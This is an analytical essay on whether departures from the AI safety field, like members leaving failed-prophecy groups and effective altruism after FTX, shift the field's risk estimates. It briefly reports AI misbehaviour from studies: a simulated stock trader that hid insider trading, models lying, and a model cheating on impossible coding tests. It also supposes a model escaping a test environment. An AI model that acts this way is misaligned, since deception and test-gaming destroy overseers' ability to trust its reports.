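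Newcomers could instead strengthen the effect. Sunstein and Vermeule expect that a shrinking group may attract even more committed members. *Radicalisation* (Carvalho and Sacks, 2023) presents a formal model of radical movements in which the warning sign is an organization screening out moderates and recruiting only radicals. The group shrinks at first but later grows larger and more extreme. A safety organization that reacted to a crisis by screening applicants harder for commitment might follow the same pattern.

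The model also requires that the shock doesn't change the minds of the people who stay. If the five remaining colleagues each lowered their estimate by 10 points because of what they had learned, the group's mean would be back at 40%. The model would then have correctly predicted who left but not the effect on the group's mean. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after the shock to detect such a change in the stayers' estimates.

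### The argument over effective altruism

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. In December, the Effective Altruism Forum post *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now* predicted that the people who held the movement's beliefs least strongly would leave. It also mentioned bad press and the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford intended for the movement's conferences. The post warned that the people who remained might be worse at noticing weaknesses in their beliefs, and suggested that organisers try to produce moderately rather than highly engaged members.

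Some readers agreed with the warning, and one of them said that effective altruists often valued alignment with the movement over expertise. Another reader doubted that the movement was running short of critics, because the forum had carried almost non-stop criticism since the collapse. Others replied that the main organizations showed little sign of acting on the criticism and that it would probably stop within months. One first-time commenter, who did not identify as an effective altruist, remarked, "So, I didn't evaporate", and thought the criticism based on Bankman-Fried was shallow.

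The most sceptical reader said that the model's only empirical support was the "three anecdotes" in Yudkowsky's essay, and that it had no statistical analysis, in-depth case studies or record of practitioners using it successfully. This reader also said that almost all social science is wrong, which another participant reasonably called too sweeping. The complaint about evidence is fair, however. Nobody in the thread supplied any, and nobody had figures on how many people had left or what they believed.

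Another objection was that the people most committed to the movement's stated values might be the ones to leave. Among those who might leave, a commenter listed people who cared deeply about transparency in charities, people who could not reconcile the purchase of Wytham Abbey with evidence-based giving, and people who thought effective altruists did not live up to their principles. Others might worry that a visible connection with the movement would hurt their careers or their ability to do good. The commenter thought the only group on the list that clearly fitted the model was people who simply did not want to share the movement's bad reputation.

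If this is right, the effect of the departures depends on which belief a researcher measures. Suppose the people who care most about transparency resign and the people most loyal to the movement's institutions stay. Average loyalty rises, as the model predicts, but average commitment to transparency falls. Another participant had noticed some people expressing unconditional allegiance to the community instead of to its principles, which suggests that people can be loyal to the community without being committed to its principles.

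### Good news and bad news about AI

The collapse of FTX damaged effective altruism's finances and reputation, but it was not evidence about whether people can control advanced AI. Someone who left in disgust could have had a p(doom) of 1% or 90%. Departures after a shock change the AI safety field's average p(doom) only if people's likelihood of leaving varies with their p(doom).

Good news about AI could lead the least worried people to leave safety work. For example, if researchers found a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, people who had been only just worried enough to do safety work might decide that the field no longer needed them.

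In the threshold model with the original inputs, people joined if their p(doom) was above 10%, and the joiners' average, taken in log-odds, was 23%. Suppose the discovery halves everyone's odds of disaster, and anyone whose p(doom) drops below 10% leaves. The average would fall to 13% if everyone stayed, but 45% of the members leave, and the average among the rest is 20%. An outsider might think the field had mostly ignored the good news, even though every member had accepted it.

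With a bell curve and a fixed threshold, the average still falls however good the news is, as long as everyone's log-odds shift by the same amount. For good news to raise the average, as in Yudkowsky's account of cults, the people who stay must be less persuaded by it than the people who leave.

Bad news, such as a model escaping from a test environment, should push out the most worried people, who may decide that their frontier lab is making the danger worse or that research cannot succeed in time. The least worried have less reason to leave, because the news makes safety work seem more necessary. Suppose three colleagues at a lab have p(doom)s of 20%, 40% and 60%, and the escape doubles the odds each gives to doom. Their estimates rise to 33%, 57% and 75%, and their mean rises from 40% to 55%. If the most worried colleague then resigns, the mean drops to 45%, which hides most of the increase.

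That person might instead stay and object, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" rather than "exit". Or they might resign to work for a group that campaigns for a pause, which would lower the lab's average but not the field's.

Some events are good news to one person and bad news to another. If testers catch an AI model deceiving them, one researcher may worry that it tried, while another is reassured that they caught it. To test the evaporative cooling model, researchers would need to ask people how they interpret such an event before finding out who leaves. Otherwise they could call the event good news if the sceptics left and bad news if the pessimists did, and the evaporative cooling model would fit either way.

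## What happens to groups whose prophecies fail

A prophecy with a date is an unusually clear test of a belief, because everyone knows by the next day whether it was right. Social scientists have studied groups that predicted the end of the world to find out whether the believers leave, lose heart or grow more fervent. Their most famous case is the flying-saucer group that Yudkowsky used to introduce evaporative cooling, though much of the standard account of that group now looks wrong.

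### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian.

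Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, learned of the prediction from a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. They described what happened in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), which calls Martin "Marian Keech". On the night of 20 December the group waited for a saucer that never came. Early the next morning Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The believers had been turning most reporters away, but now they called the newspapers themselves.

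The psychologists took this as a sudden effort to win converts. They thought winning converts eased the believers' cognitive dissonance, because each new convert makes a belief seem more likely to be true. They expected such an effort only under five conditions: the believers hold the belief deeply and act on it, they have made commitments that are hard to undo, the prediction is specific, it plainly fails, and the believers support one another.

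### What the researchers' notes show

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with 1950s UFO magazines and with the researchers' own notes from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. Kelly concluded that the book's central claims are false.

The psychologists' argument depends on the group having done little recruiting before the flood was due. The psychologists admitted to a brief burst of publicity in August and September 1954, but wrote that apparently none of the more than fifty people who received Charles Laughead's first announcement had published it. Kelly found the announcement in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, and a sequel in October. As early as April, Martin had recorded messages telling her to gather friends and spread the news. Other messages made Lillian Laughead the secretary, with the job of writing to every flying-saucer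 club she could reach. The researchers' notes also describe members pressing five visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the saved.

Some of Kelly's evidence is weaker because it dates from 18 and 19 December, when reporters were already crowding the house and the saucers had already failed to arrive once. The psychologists could count recruiting on those days as a response to disappointment, but disappointment doesn't explain the messages from April or the letters from the autumn.

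By Christmas Day, one observer saw people waiting for a sign but no recruiting. The psychologists blamed the group's breakup on legal trouble, because Martin had fled Chicago to avoid being committed to a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. A writer at Discover who had just read their book noted that the group broke up within a few weeks, and saw little evidence that anyone but Martin believed for more than a few days.

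Kelly's evidence that Martin recanted is a 1955 interview in which she said she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a catastrophe. She later gained new followers under the name Sister Thedra, and they filled 24 volumes with her teachings. None of these defends the flood prophecy or the message that replaced it, but she never stopped believing in messages from space. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads recanted. Charles Laughead suggested that their spirits may have been lifted, which sounds more like reinterpreting the prophecy than rejecting it.

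The notes also show the researchers steering the group. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken pretended to have doubts and asked him for help. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger recorded that Martin brightened and began to write, producing the message about the cancelled flood.

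Laughead's reply is close to a textbook statement of cognitive dissonance, and Riecken didn't script it. But nobody can know whether Martin would have produced the new message without Riecken. By one estimate, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the membership. One observer faked messages from space, and the group took the arrival of other observers as a supernatural sign.

Kelly concludes that the authors misled their readers deliberately, while admitting that history is silent on whether they still believed their own theory.

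### Whether the theory survives

Defenders of cognitive dissonance theory reply that it never depended on the study of one flying-saucer group. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a response to a New Yorker article that questioned whether the phenomenon exists, points to many other studies of people who make hard decisions or act against their values. It adds that the theory never predicted that belief always intensifies after a prophecy fails, or that any intensification lasts.

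*Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already criticized scholars for judging the theory only by whether believers go out and recruit. The historian Aaron Gulyas similarly told The Debrief, for *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly's focus on recruiting was narrow and that he would have liked more about how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. Gulyas accepted that the study had ethical problems but thought they did less damage to the idea of dissonance than Kelly believed.

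Kelly's paper has an answer to Gulyas. The psychologists did not expect Christians to give up Christianity when a preacher named the wrong date for the Second Coming, so by their own standard a general belief in UFOs doesn't count as a failed belief that survived. This seems right as a criticism of the book, but no one measured whether the failure made Martin more or less devoted to the things she went on believing.

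These replies defend dissonance as a theory of individual minds. They offer much less support for the claim that a group grows more fervent when its prophecy fails, which needs evidence about other groups.

### Forty-two days underground

In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first attempt to repeat the finding. They studied a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear war and had built fallout shelters. *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) reports that 135 believers entered the shelters and 103 stayed for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out.

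Thirty-two people, or 24%, left early, but they may not have left the group, and the accounts of the study don't cover the group's later membership. The group did not try to recruit anyone afterwards, although reporters gave its members many chances to do so.

Conviction apparently held. As Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, retells it, the group met at its church a few hours after emerging, and the prophet asked whether they had had victory. They answered together that they had. On rereading her recorded prophecies they decided that none had actually predicted an imminent attack, and that God had been testing them and using them to warn the world. (Kelly cites the study as a case in which conviction did not endure, which is hard to square with these accounts.)

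Balch and colleagues were not entirely convinced, because Hardyck and Braden relied on interviews after the event. In Balch and colleagues' own research, members' memories of how they had reacted often differed from what observers had seen. Early departures could also have made the group look firmer than it was. If the 135 were on average 80% confident in their prophet and the 32 who left early were 50% confident, the other 103 would average 89% without anyone's faith having grown.

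### A sect with twenty dates

Balch and colleagues followed a small Baha'i sect in Missoula, Montana, which the main Baha'i faith disowns. Its leader, Leland Jensen, predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. The researchers joined the group's activities about a month beforehand, with Jensen's permission, and waited with believers in three shelters. Over the next six months they interviewed 41 followers in four states. They judged that the group met all five of Festinger's conditions.

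About 150 people had planned to enter shelters. Around 80 attended a feast in Missoula on the eve of the predicted war. The next feast, on 16 May, drew 36 people, and by late September attendance had fallen to 11. But some of the 80 were only friends and relatives, and many who stopped coming still said they believed in Jensen. After six months the researchers found only four people in Missoula who had stopped believing, though three of them had been central figures. Outside Montana nearly everyone stopped believing. The whole Arkansas group left, and perhaps five believers remained in Colorado and Wyoming, although the figures for those states rest on only eight interviews.

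The Missoula believers who stayed were badly shaken. Some who had seemed certain in April now said they had always had doubts. Jensen moved the predicted date of the war to 7 May, when the community shelter was almost empty, and then to 22 or 23 May. As far as the researchers could tell, no one believed the last prediction.

Recruiting collapsed after the prophecy failed. Before April the sect had centered on teaching its faith, mainly through introductory meetings for people interested in joining, but these meetings stopped. Jensen brought a box of books to the May feast and urged his followers to teach as never before, but nobody took a copy. By 1982 some teaching had resumed, and the newer members were generally keener on it than those who had joined before the failed date.

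Balch and colleagues thought the circumstances of the failure mattered more than individual psychology. Martin's followers were together in one house and had an explanation within hours. Jensen's were scattered across several shelters in four states, and heard his explanations late and by word of mouth. This may well explain why Jensen's followers became discouraged. But the researchers relied on Festinger's description of Martin's group, so part of the difference they were trying to explain may never have existed.

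Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, went on setting dates, twenty in all by 1995. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, describe how ordinary members responded:

| Predictions | Members' preparations | Mood afterwards | Recruiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, nuclear war | Shelters, food stores and thousands of leaflets | Confused and disheartened | Stopped |
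| 1986, Halley's comet hits the earth | Almost none | Business as usual | No increase |
| 1990–1995, eighteen smaller disasters | A few people stored supplies or camped outdoors | Little disappointment | Continued, seldom mentioning the dates |

The members had learned to protect themselves. In 1980 they made excuses after the date had passed, but by 1986 they made them in advance, saying for example that the comet might be a test or that Jensen was only human. A former vice president of the sect's council said people had become immune to the predictions.

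The leaders reacted much more as Festinger would have expected. After each failure they sent out more press releases, some as far as the Vatican, and urged members to recruit. Chase once claimed a 100% record after a long run of failures. Even the leaders eventually hedged, and switched from predicting global war to predicting disasters that would do them less harm if they didn't happen.

The sect survived all this, and in 1994 it had 66 members in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere. People left faster in the 1990s than before, but mostly because of doctrine and a new governing council that interfered in their private lives. A researcher who knew only that the sect's prophecies had failed and that members had left would probably have mistaken the failures for the main reason they left.

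### Jehovah's Witnesses

The Jehovah's Witnesses have predicted the end more than once and are far larger than any group described so far. In 1970 Joseph Zygmunt reviewed their recruiting and found that it fell after failed predictions. In 1989 Richard Singelenberg found that a failed prophecy for 1975 had also harmed recruiting by Dutch Witnesses. Kelly summarises both studies but gives no figures for how many people left or how firmly those who stayed believed. The movement survived, so a group can outlast its failed prophecies and still find it harder to win converts.

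The title of Singelenberg's article quotes the phrase "It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff". This is roughly how believers would describe evaporative cooling, with the failure driving out people whose faith was weak. That explanation is comforting to those who stayed, so it would need checking against what the leavers had believed.

### Counting only the survivors

Melton reviewed reports of such groups and argued that they seldom fall apart after a failed prediction, because the prediction is only one part of what they believe. Members usually decide that the event took place invisibly. In 1814, when the 64-year-old English prophet Joanna Southcott failed to give birth to a promised holy child, a follower said the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven. Members also turn to one another for reassurance rather than to the public. In another influential review, published in 1999,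 Lorne Dawson put less weight on recruiting than Festinger had but agreed that many groups survive.

Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) argues that groups seem more likely to survive failed prophecies than they are because of survivorship bias, the error of judging all cases by those that lasted long enough to be studied. Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world and 70 dissolve within a year. If scholars later find all 30 survivors but only one in ten of the others, they will calculate a survival rate of 81% (30 of 37 groups) when the true rate is 30%.

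Kelly also rechecked the cases. Of five groups that Melton had listed as survivors, two had disintegrated at once, one had lost many of its members and the fate of another was impossible to verify. Dawson's list included a Canadian group that was already defunct according to Dawson's own source. Both reviewers had counted Martin's group as a survivor. Kelly found that even among the published cases, the most common outcome was that the group ended. Groups that based their predictions on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations.

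Researchers who join a group before its predicted date avoid part of the survivorship bias, because they observe the group whether or not it survives. Festinger's team and Balch's both did this. But both teams had heard of their groups through the local press, and a group that dissolved before any newspaper covered it would probably go unrecorded.

The two sides also mean different things by survival. Melton could point out that Martin was still respected among UFO believers thirty years later, while Kelly could reply that Martin's 1954 followers had gone. Jensen's sect lost three branches or most of them, but it still counts as a survivor if any remnant is enough.

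The end of a group also doesn't show that the failed prophecy caused it. Local flying-saucer clubs in the 1950s often lasted only a few months without any failed prophecy. To measure the effect of a failure, researchers would need to know how long similar groups last without one, and neither side of this argument has that comparison.

### When a movement splits

A disappointed movement can also divide. William Miller, an American preacher with an estimated 50,000 followers, first expected Christ to return in 1843. After two revisions, his followers settled on 22 October 1844. Festinger and colleagues wrote that the movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845, but Melton pointed out that it has millions of heirs today.

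Miller admitted the error. Some followers chose new dates, and a group that expected the Second Coming in 1854 gave rise to a separate church. Fewer people accepted each new date than the one before. Others followed Hiram Edson, who decided that on 22 October Christ had entered the inner room of a temple in heaven instead of coming down to earth. They became the Seventh-day Adventists, who still expect the Second Coming but don't set a date for it.

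A split like this sorts people by belief, as happens when employees with different p(doom)s exchange employers. Suppose 1,000 followers are on average 50% confident that someone can calculate the date. If 300 with an average of 80% leave to set a new one, the other 700 must average about 37%. A visitor to the smaller branch would find a group that seemed to have grown more certain after being wrong, and a visitor to the larger one would find a group that had learned its lesson. The movement's average hasn't changed. (These figures are invented, as no one surveyed the Millerites.)

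### Who left and what the others believed

Some of the departures fit Yudkowsky's model. Several of Martin's less committed followers left before her final deadline passed. Almost all of the 36 people at Jensen's feast in May 1980 had been among the most active members, so the less active ones had left first. Edson's story comes closest to the model's full sequence. His group waited for Christ in a barn, and at dawn some of them gave up and went home. Those who remained prayed together, persuaded one another that God would reveal their mistake, and set off to encourage other believers. Adventist historians passed down this story, though, so it comes from the side that stayed.

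The model also requires that the failure leave the beliefs of those who stay roughly unchanged, but in Missoula the active members at that feast were less convinced than they had been a month earlier. Three of the four defectors had been central figures rather than marginal doubters. By the 1990s, the people who had lived through the failures of the 1980s were the least likely to take a new date seriously. After fifteen years of departures, the remaining core was loyal to Jensen but mostly ignored his predictions.

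Outsiders could easily have missed this because Jensen and Chase, whose confidence barely wavered, wrote the press releases and appeared on the sect's television programme. Anyone judging the group by its public statements would have concluded that failure had made it more fanatical, even though one of Jensen's staunchest supporters was telling prospective members to ignore the dates.

Festinger and Yudkowsky offered rival explanations of why groups become more fervent after being proved wrong. It is doubtful that the groups researchers watched most closely did become more fervent, apart from a few leaders. None of the studies of these groups recorded each member's conviction before the predicted date and then followed both leavers and stayers, so they cannot show how much of any change came from departures. They do suggest that a clear failure lowers belief among many of the people who stay,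 which would offset some or all of the rise in fervor that evaporative cooling predicts.

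## People who left or stayed after lowering their estimates

In a simple model of exit, people who stop believing that AI is very dangerous stop working on AI safety. At least one researcher has described doing roughly this. Other first-person accounts come from people who lowered their estimates a great deal but kept their jobs, and from people who had never worked in the field.

### Accounts of a change of mind

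Someone trained in mathematics and computer science, who had once thought AI safety would be a good fit, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that three biases had produced most of their belief in AI risk. The first was language. "Self-driving car" suggests a driver with intentions, while "pre-driven car" suggests a machine that follows its makers' rules. After rewording the arguments for AI risk in this way, the author no longer found any of them convincing. The second was a wish for significance. The author's skills could already bring money, fun and respect, and preventing extinction would add cosmic importance. The third was anchoring. People write the number of possible future lives in powers of ten but probabilities as percentages, so they seldom consider a probability small enough to offset the stakes.

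These are reasons to distrust a belief, but they aren't evidence about AI, which several readers asked for. The author also seems never to have taken a job in AI safety, so the change of mind kept them out of the field. This is selective entry, and no survey of safety workers would have recorded it as a departure.

Another forum user described generally moving away from the view that extinction risk from AI was real or relevant. They had come to think that human values are simpler to teach than they had assumed, and that an AI is unlikely to fake good behavior during training while keeping other goals. They also expected companies to spend heavily on controlling AI because uncontrolled AI is bad for business. They didn't mention a job, so it's unclear whether changing their mind led them to leave the field.

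It does cite the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who with Nora Belrose is among the best-known critics of pessimism about alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). But people can argue for a low estimate without having held a high one, so only those whose earlier views are known can show how a large revision affects a career.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso is the clearest case of a researcher who changed his mind and left. He had worked at the safety organizations Redwood Research and FAR AI. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

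A month earlier, Garriga-Alonso (2025) had explained his reasons in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* The classic worry was that heavy training would make AI systems value things that humans don't, but he saw models get better at following their developers' intentions as training increased. In one experiment, an AI stock trader traded illegally on inside information and hid it, but instructions strongly discouraging this cut the rate to nearly zero. In another, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and reduced its lies from 25% to 5%. He also pointed out that models' written reasoning had never shown them scheming to take over the world.

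He said he was fairly convinced but not certain, and some readers thought he was wrong about the evidence. One said that models lied to them every day, for example by inventing quotations. Another cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even when told to report the problem instead.

His decision to leave depended on more than how large he thought the risk was. In a reply to a researcher at Anthropic, he said the company's alignment staff should keep going and everyone else should do something else. He thought the world would be in terrible shape if they all quit at once. His claim was that enough people already worked on the problem, which someone with a much higher p(doom) could also believe.

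He also stayed close to the field. His essay listed other problems that deserved attention, including animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds and the danger of one person gaining permanent power. MATS lists him as an independent researcher whose subjects include AI welfare and scalable oversight, which is a standard topic in alignment. He would appear as a departure in FAR AI's records but would still be on a list of MATS mentors.

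Leaving an employer is an even poorer guide when beliefs have not changed. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving described leaving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and planning to focus on alignment next. A study that counted resignations would count this one the same way as Garriga-Alonso's.

### Optimists who stayed

The best counterexample to the simple exit model is David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January 2026, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. His estimated odds of extinction fell by a factor of between 8 and 19. With the 10% threshold used in the arithmetic of self-selected groups, the model implies he would have left. Transformer still described him as a programme director and reported that he was optimistic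 about using AI to help oversee AI.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also grew more hopeful and stayed. His *Alignment is not solved* describes alignment as increasingly solvable, although some early reasoning models had lied a lot or cheated on tests of their code. He told Transformer that companies can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. But he thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode" because no model is really superhuman yet. Leike gave no p(doom) and had been optimistic since at least 2022, so the size of the change is unclear.

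Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Leike's at Anthropic, is less useful as a counterexample. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he was quite positive about the alignment of current models and very worried about later ones. Good news about current models need not lower p(doom) for someone who expects the hard part to come later. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives another reason why it need not, which is that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

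Some people's low estimates also depend on safety work continuing, so they cannot treat those estimates as a reason to resign. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than expected. He has also written that political will, international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

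Not everyone in the field was becoming more hopeful. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* noticed the trend toward optimism but found that the optimists argued their case poorly. *Have we already lost?* (April 2026) reported that its author and others nearby had become more pessimistic about the field's plan. If optimists and pessimists both stay, the field's average risk estimate may barely change even when its members' estimates change a lot.

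### The argument that 1% is enough

Even a very low estimate of the risk can justify safety work, because extinction would kill everyone. The LessWrong post *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety* reports a conversation with a safety researcher who was fairly sure alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he told people this, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%.

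The post's author argued that people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps a hundred times less important, even if 1% of something huge is still huge, and that their friends should let them step back. The author worried that the social circle around AI risk makes it harder for people to change their minds. A commenter objected that alignment by default is a minority opinion. The author agreed that nobody should be 99% sure of it after considering what others think, but still wanted people to plan for worlds in which alignment turns out to be easy.

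The value of one career can be written as

expected lives saved = p × r × N

where p is the chance of extinction without that person's work, r is the share of the risk that the work removes, and N is the number of people alive. Suppose a researcher expects to remove one-millionth of the risk. With eight billion people alive, the work saves an expected 4,000 lives if p is 50% and 80 lives if p is 1%. If the same person could save 100 lives in another job, they should stay at 50% and leave at 1%, and the two jobs are equally good at 1.25%. (The one-millionth and the 100 lives are invented.)

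So the 1% argument works only if r is large enough and the alternatives are poor enough. A researcher who expected to remove one part in 100,000 of the risk would save an expected 800 lives at a p of 1% and should stay. Nobody can measure r nearly this precisely, so two people with the same p(doom) can reasonably make opposite choices. If N also includes everyone who might live in the future, almost no p is low enough to justify leaving. The person who described the three biases came to distrust this kind of reasoning.

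In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers reasoned that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million expected lives. This figure assumes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is one five-hundredth of the risk if the risk is 50%, but a tenth of it if the risk is 1%. People who lower their p(doom) therefore can't keep the eight million figure unless they also come to think that their work removes a far larger share of the risk.

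Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of an institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who moved into AI safety after winning a Fields Medal. Gowers was less worried than Tsimerman and agreed to join partly because he was unsure how worried to be. Such uncertainty can therefore bring less worried people into the field as well as keep them there.

Other people have lowered their estimates substantially and still think AI matters. *My AI vibes are shifting* goes from about 5% to 1% and still calls AI a very serious issue. One commenter went from around 10% to below 5%, and attributed most of the remaining risk to bad governance and misuse rather than misaligned AI. *Varieties of doom* gives a less flattering explanation of such shifts, arguing that "doom" covers many layered outcomes and that people who stop believing in one move their anxiety to another.

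If everyone accepted the 1% argument, selective exit would hardly affect the field's average risk estimate, just as a 1% threshold for joining had little effect in the threshold model. Optimists who stayed would pull the average down, and surveys would show their changes of mind.

The same argument may also discourage people from reporting a low number. *Varieties of doom* describes how someone who gives a p(doom) of 5% may then be asked how they can justify gambling with everyone's lives. A researcher who expects that question may find it easier to stay quiet, or to leave without giving a reason.

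### How many people leave, and their reasons

The best retention figures cover effective altruism rather than AI safety. A later part of *Retention in EA* gives these estimates:

| Involvement in effective altruism | Dropout over five years |
|---|---|
| Highly engaged, enthusiastic and socially integrated | 10% |
| Among roughly the 2,000 most engaged people | 20% |
| Highly engaged by their own account but not socially integrated | 30% |
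| Member of Giving What We Can but not otherwise involved | 40% |

Members of Giving What We Can pledge part of their income to charity. A dropout rate of 20% over five years is about 4.4% a year. In a separate check of 129 people who had attended an online conference and then taken significant action, about six, or 4.7%, had left a job with an effective altruist employer and had no other contact with the movement's main organizing body. The similar rates are encouraging, but with six leavers the true annual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

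The dropout figures in *More empirical data on value drift* would miss much of the movement out of AI safety. Benjamin Todd counted people as dropouts only if they stopped engaging with the community and also stopped working on paths that it considers high-impact, so a safety researcher who moved to animal welfare wouldn't count. He also didn't try to judge whether people had left for good reasons.

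For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) asked roughly 20 knowledgeable people, mostly organizers of local groups, why people leave effective altruism. The main reasons they gave were being unable to contribute, conflict or a poor cultural fit, burnout or poor mental health, and events such as moving house or having a child. A change of mind about the movement's claims was not among them.

This is some evidence against the simple exit model, but it is second-hand, and the organizers were talking about effective altruism as a whole. Someone who has lost faith in a cause may also tell a friendly organizer that they are just busy. And good news about AI bears more directly on a safety researcher's decision whether to stay than on a local group member's, because the researcher works specifically on AI risk.

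People's reasons for leaving are also hard to separate. Suppose a researcher who puts the risk at 40% accepts a salary far below what an ordinary software job would pay. Two years later the estimate has fallen to 5%, the low salary no longer seems worth it, and the researcher resigns. The researcher could honestly give money as the reason, but would have stayed on the same pay if the estimate hadn't fallen. Burnout could have the opposite effect, lowering the field's average estimate, if very worried people push themselves hardest and some of them leave from exhaustion.

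When people leave the field because they have lowered their estimates, the average rises by an amount that depends on their share of all exits. Suppose a field has 1,000 people with a mean estimate of 30%, and 200 leave over five years, as the 20% rate implies. If 20 of the 200 leave because their estimates have dropped to 5%, and the other 180 are a random selection of the rest, the mean rises to 30.5%. If 100 leave for that reason, it rises to 32.8%, and if all 200 do, it rises to 36.3%. At this dropout rate, such departures can explain a rise of a few points, but not most of the gap between the safety leaders' 25% and the machine learning authors' 5%. The effect could be larger in a field with much faster turnover.

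### Quiet exits and public conversions

Many people leave without telling anyone why. In 2014, Giving What We Can reported that 1.7% of its members left each year and another 4.7% "went silent", meaning the organization had not heard from them for two years. A study that relied on stated reasons would have covered only about a quarter of these possible leavers. Some of the silent members may have kept giving, however, and the figures describe donors rather than safety researchers.

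Researchers who become less worried have reasons to keep quiet. They have no urgent warning to give, and a public essay may annoy former colleagues whose references they still need. Garriga-Alonso is unusual among those who left because he published, partly to resist the incentive researchers have to make the problem they work on look bigger.

The people who do publish can seem more numerous than they are, because one person's change of mind can produce an essay, a long comment thread and a news article, and a reader may remember all three. The founders of Mechanize, who left AI research to speed up automation, are far better known than a safety engineer who takes a job at a bank. People who become more worried also get attention. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, for example, Robins (2026) described a rise from 3.38% a year earlier.

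News coverage makes the imbalance worse. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of extinction. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thought the resignation itself looked fairly ordinary and that news of it spread because people were already uneasy and fear attracts an audience. A researcher who resigned that same week because the danger seemed smaller would have been much less likely to make the news.

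People who lower their estimates are also easier to find if they stay in prominent jobs. Journalists can call Dalrymple or Leike and ask what they now think. Former researchers who have moved to unrelated work no longer appear on a safety team's website, and few people ask for their p(doom). Published accounts therefore probably overstate how often people stay after lowering their estimates.

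## Exit and protest by the most worried researchers

Some of the most worried people in AI safety leave their jobs because they think their employer is adding to the danger or no longer expect research to succeed in time. Their departures lower the average p(doom) of their remaining colleagues, the opposite of what happens when people who have become less worried leave.

### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

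In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organization they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice.

Hirschman started from a puzzle about the Nigerian railways. Trucks had begun to compete for long-distance freight such as peanuts, which should have forced the railways to improve, but their service stayed poor. Hirschman argued that the shippers who most needed good service had switched to trucks. The railways could survive without these shippers' money because the government covered the losses, but they had lost the customers who would have complained the loudest. He saw the same danger for state schools when the parents who care most about education move their children to private ones.

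An AI company could lose its critics in the same way. Suppose its managers change course only when at least 20% of a team objects. If ten people in a team of fifty object, the managers act. If the three who feel most strongly resign first, seven objectors remain among 47 people, or 15%, and nothing changes. (The 20% is invented.)

In Hirschman's theory, loyalty is an attachment that delays exit and so gives complaints time to work. People can still leave, and managers listen more carefully to those who might. Voice is therefore weak both when everyone can leave easily, because the critics soon go, and when nobody can leave, because they can't credibly threaten to.

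In Yudkowsky's model of evaporative cooling, doubters leave a group of believers and the average belief rises. If Hirschman's argument holds for frontier labs, the people most alarmed by a lab's conduct leave and the average p(doom) of those who remain falls, as it did when the colleague at 75% resigned from the group of five. Either way, the group loses people who would have disagreed with the majority. Both can happen in the same field at once, with a campaign for a pause losing members who have become hopeful while a lab loses staff who have become frightened.

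However, Hirschman was writing about people who care about an organization's quality, which for a lab roughly means how careful it is. Caring about that is different from having a high p(doom). A researcher with a p(doom) of 5% may resign over a skipped safety test, while a colleague at 50% may stay because every other lab looks worse.

### MIRI turns from research to campaigning

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, stayed in the AI safety field but largely gave up on technical research. In 2020 it announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had not worked out. Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on 1 April 2022, and the April Fools' Day date let readers treat it as a joke. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should aim to die with slightly more dignity.

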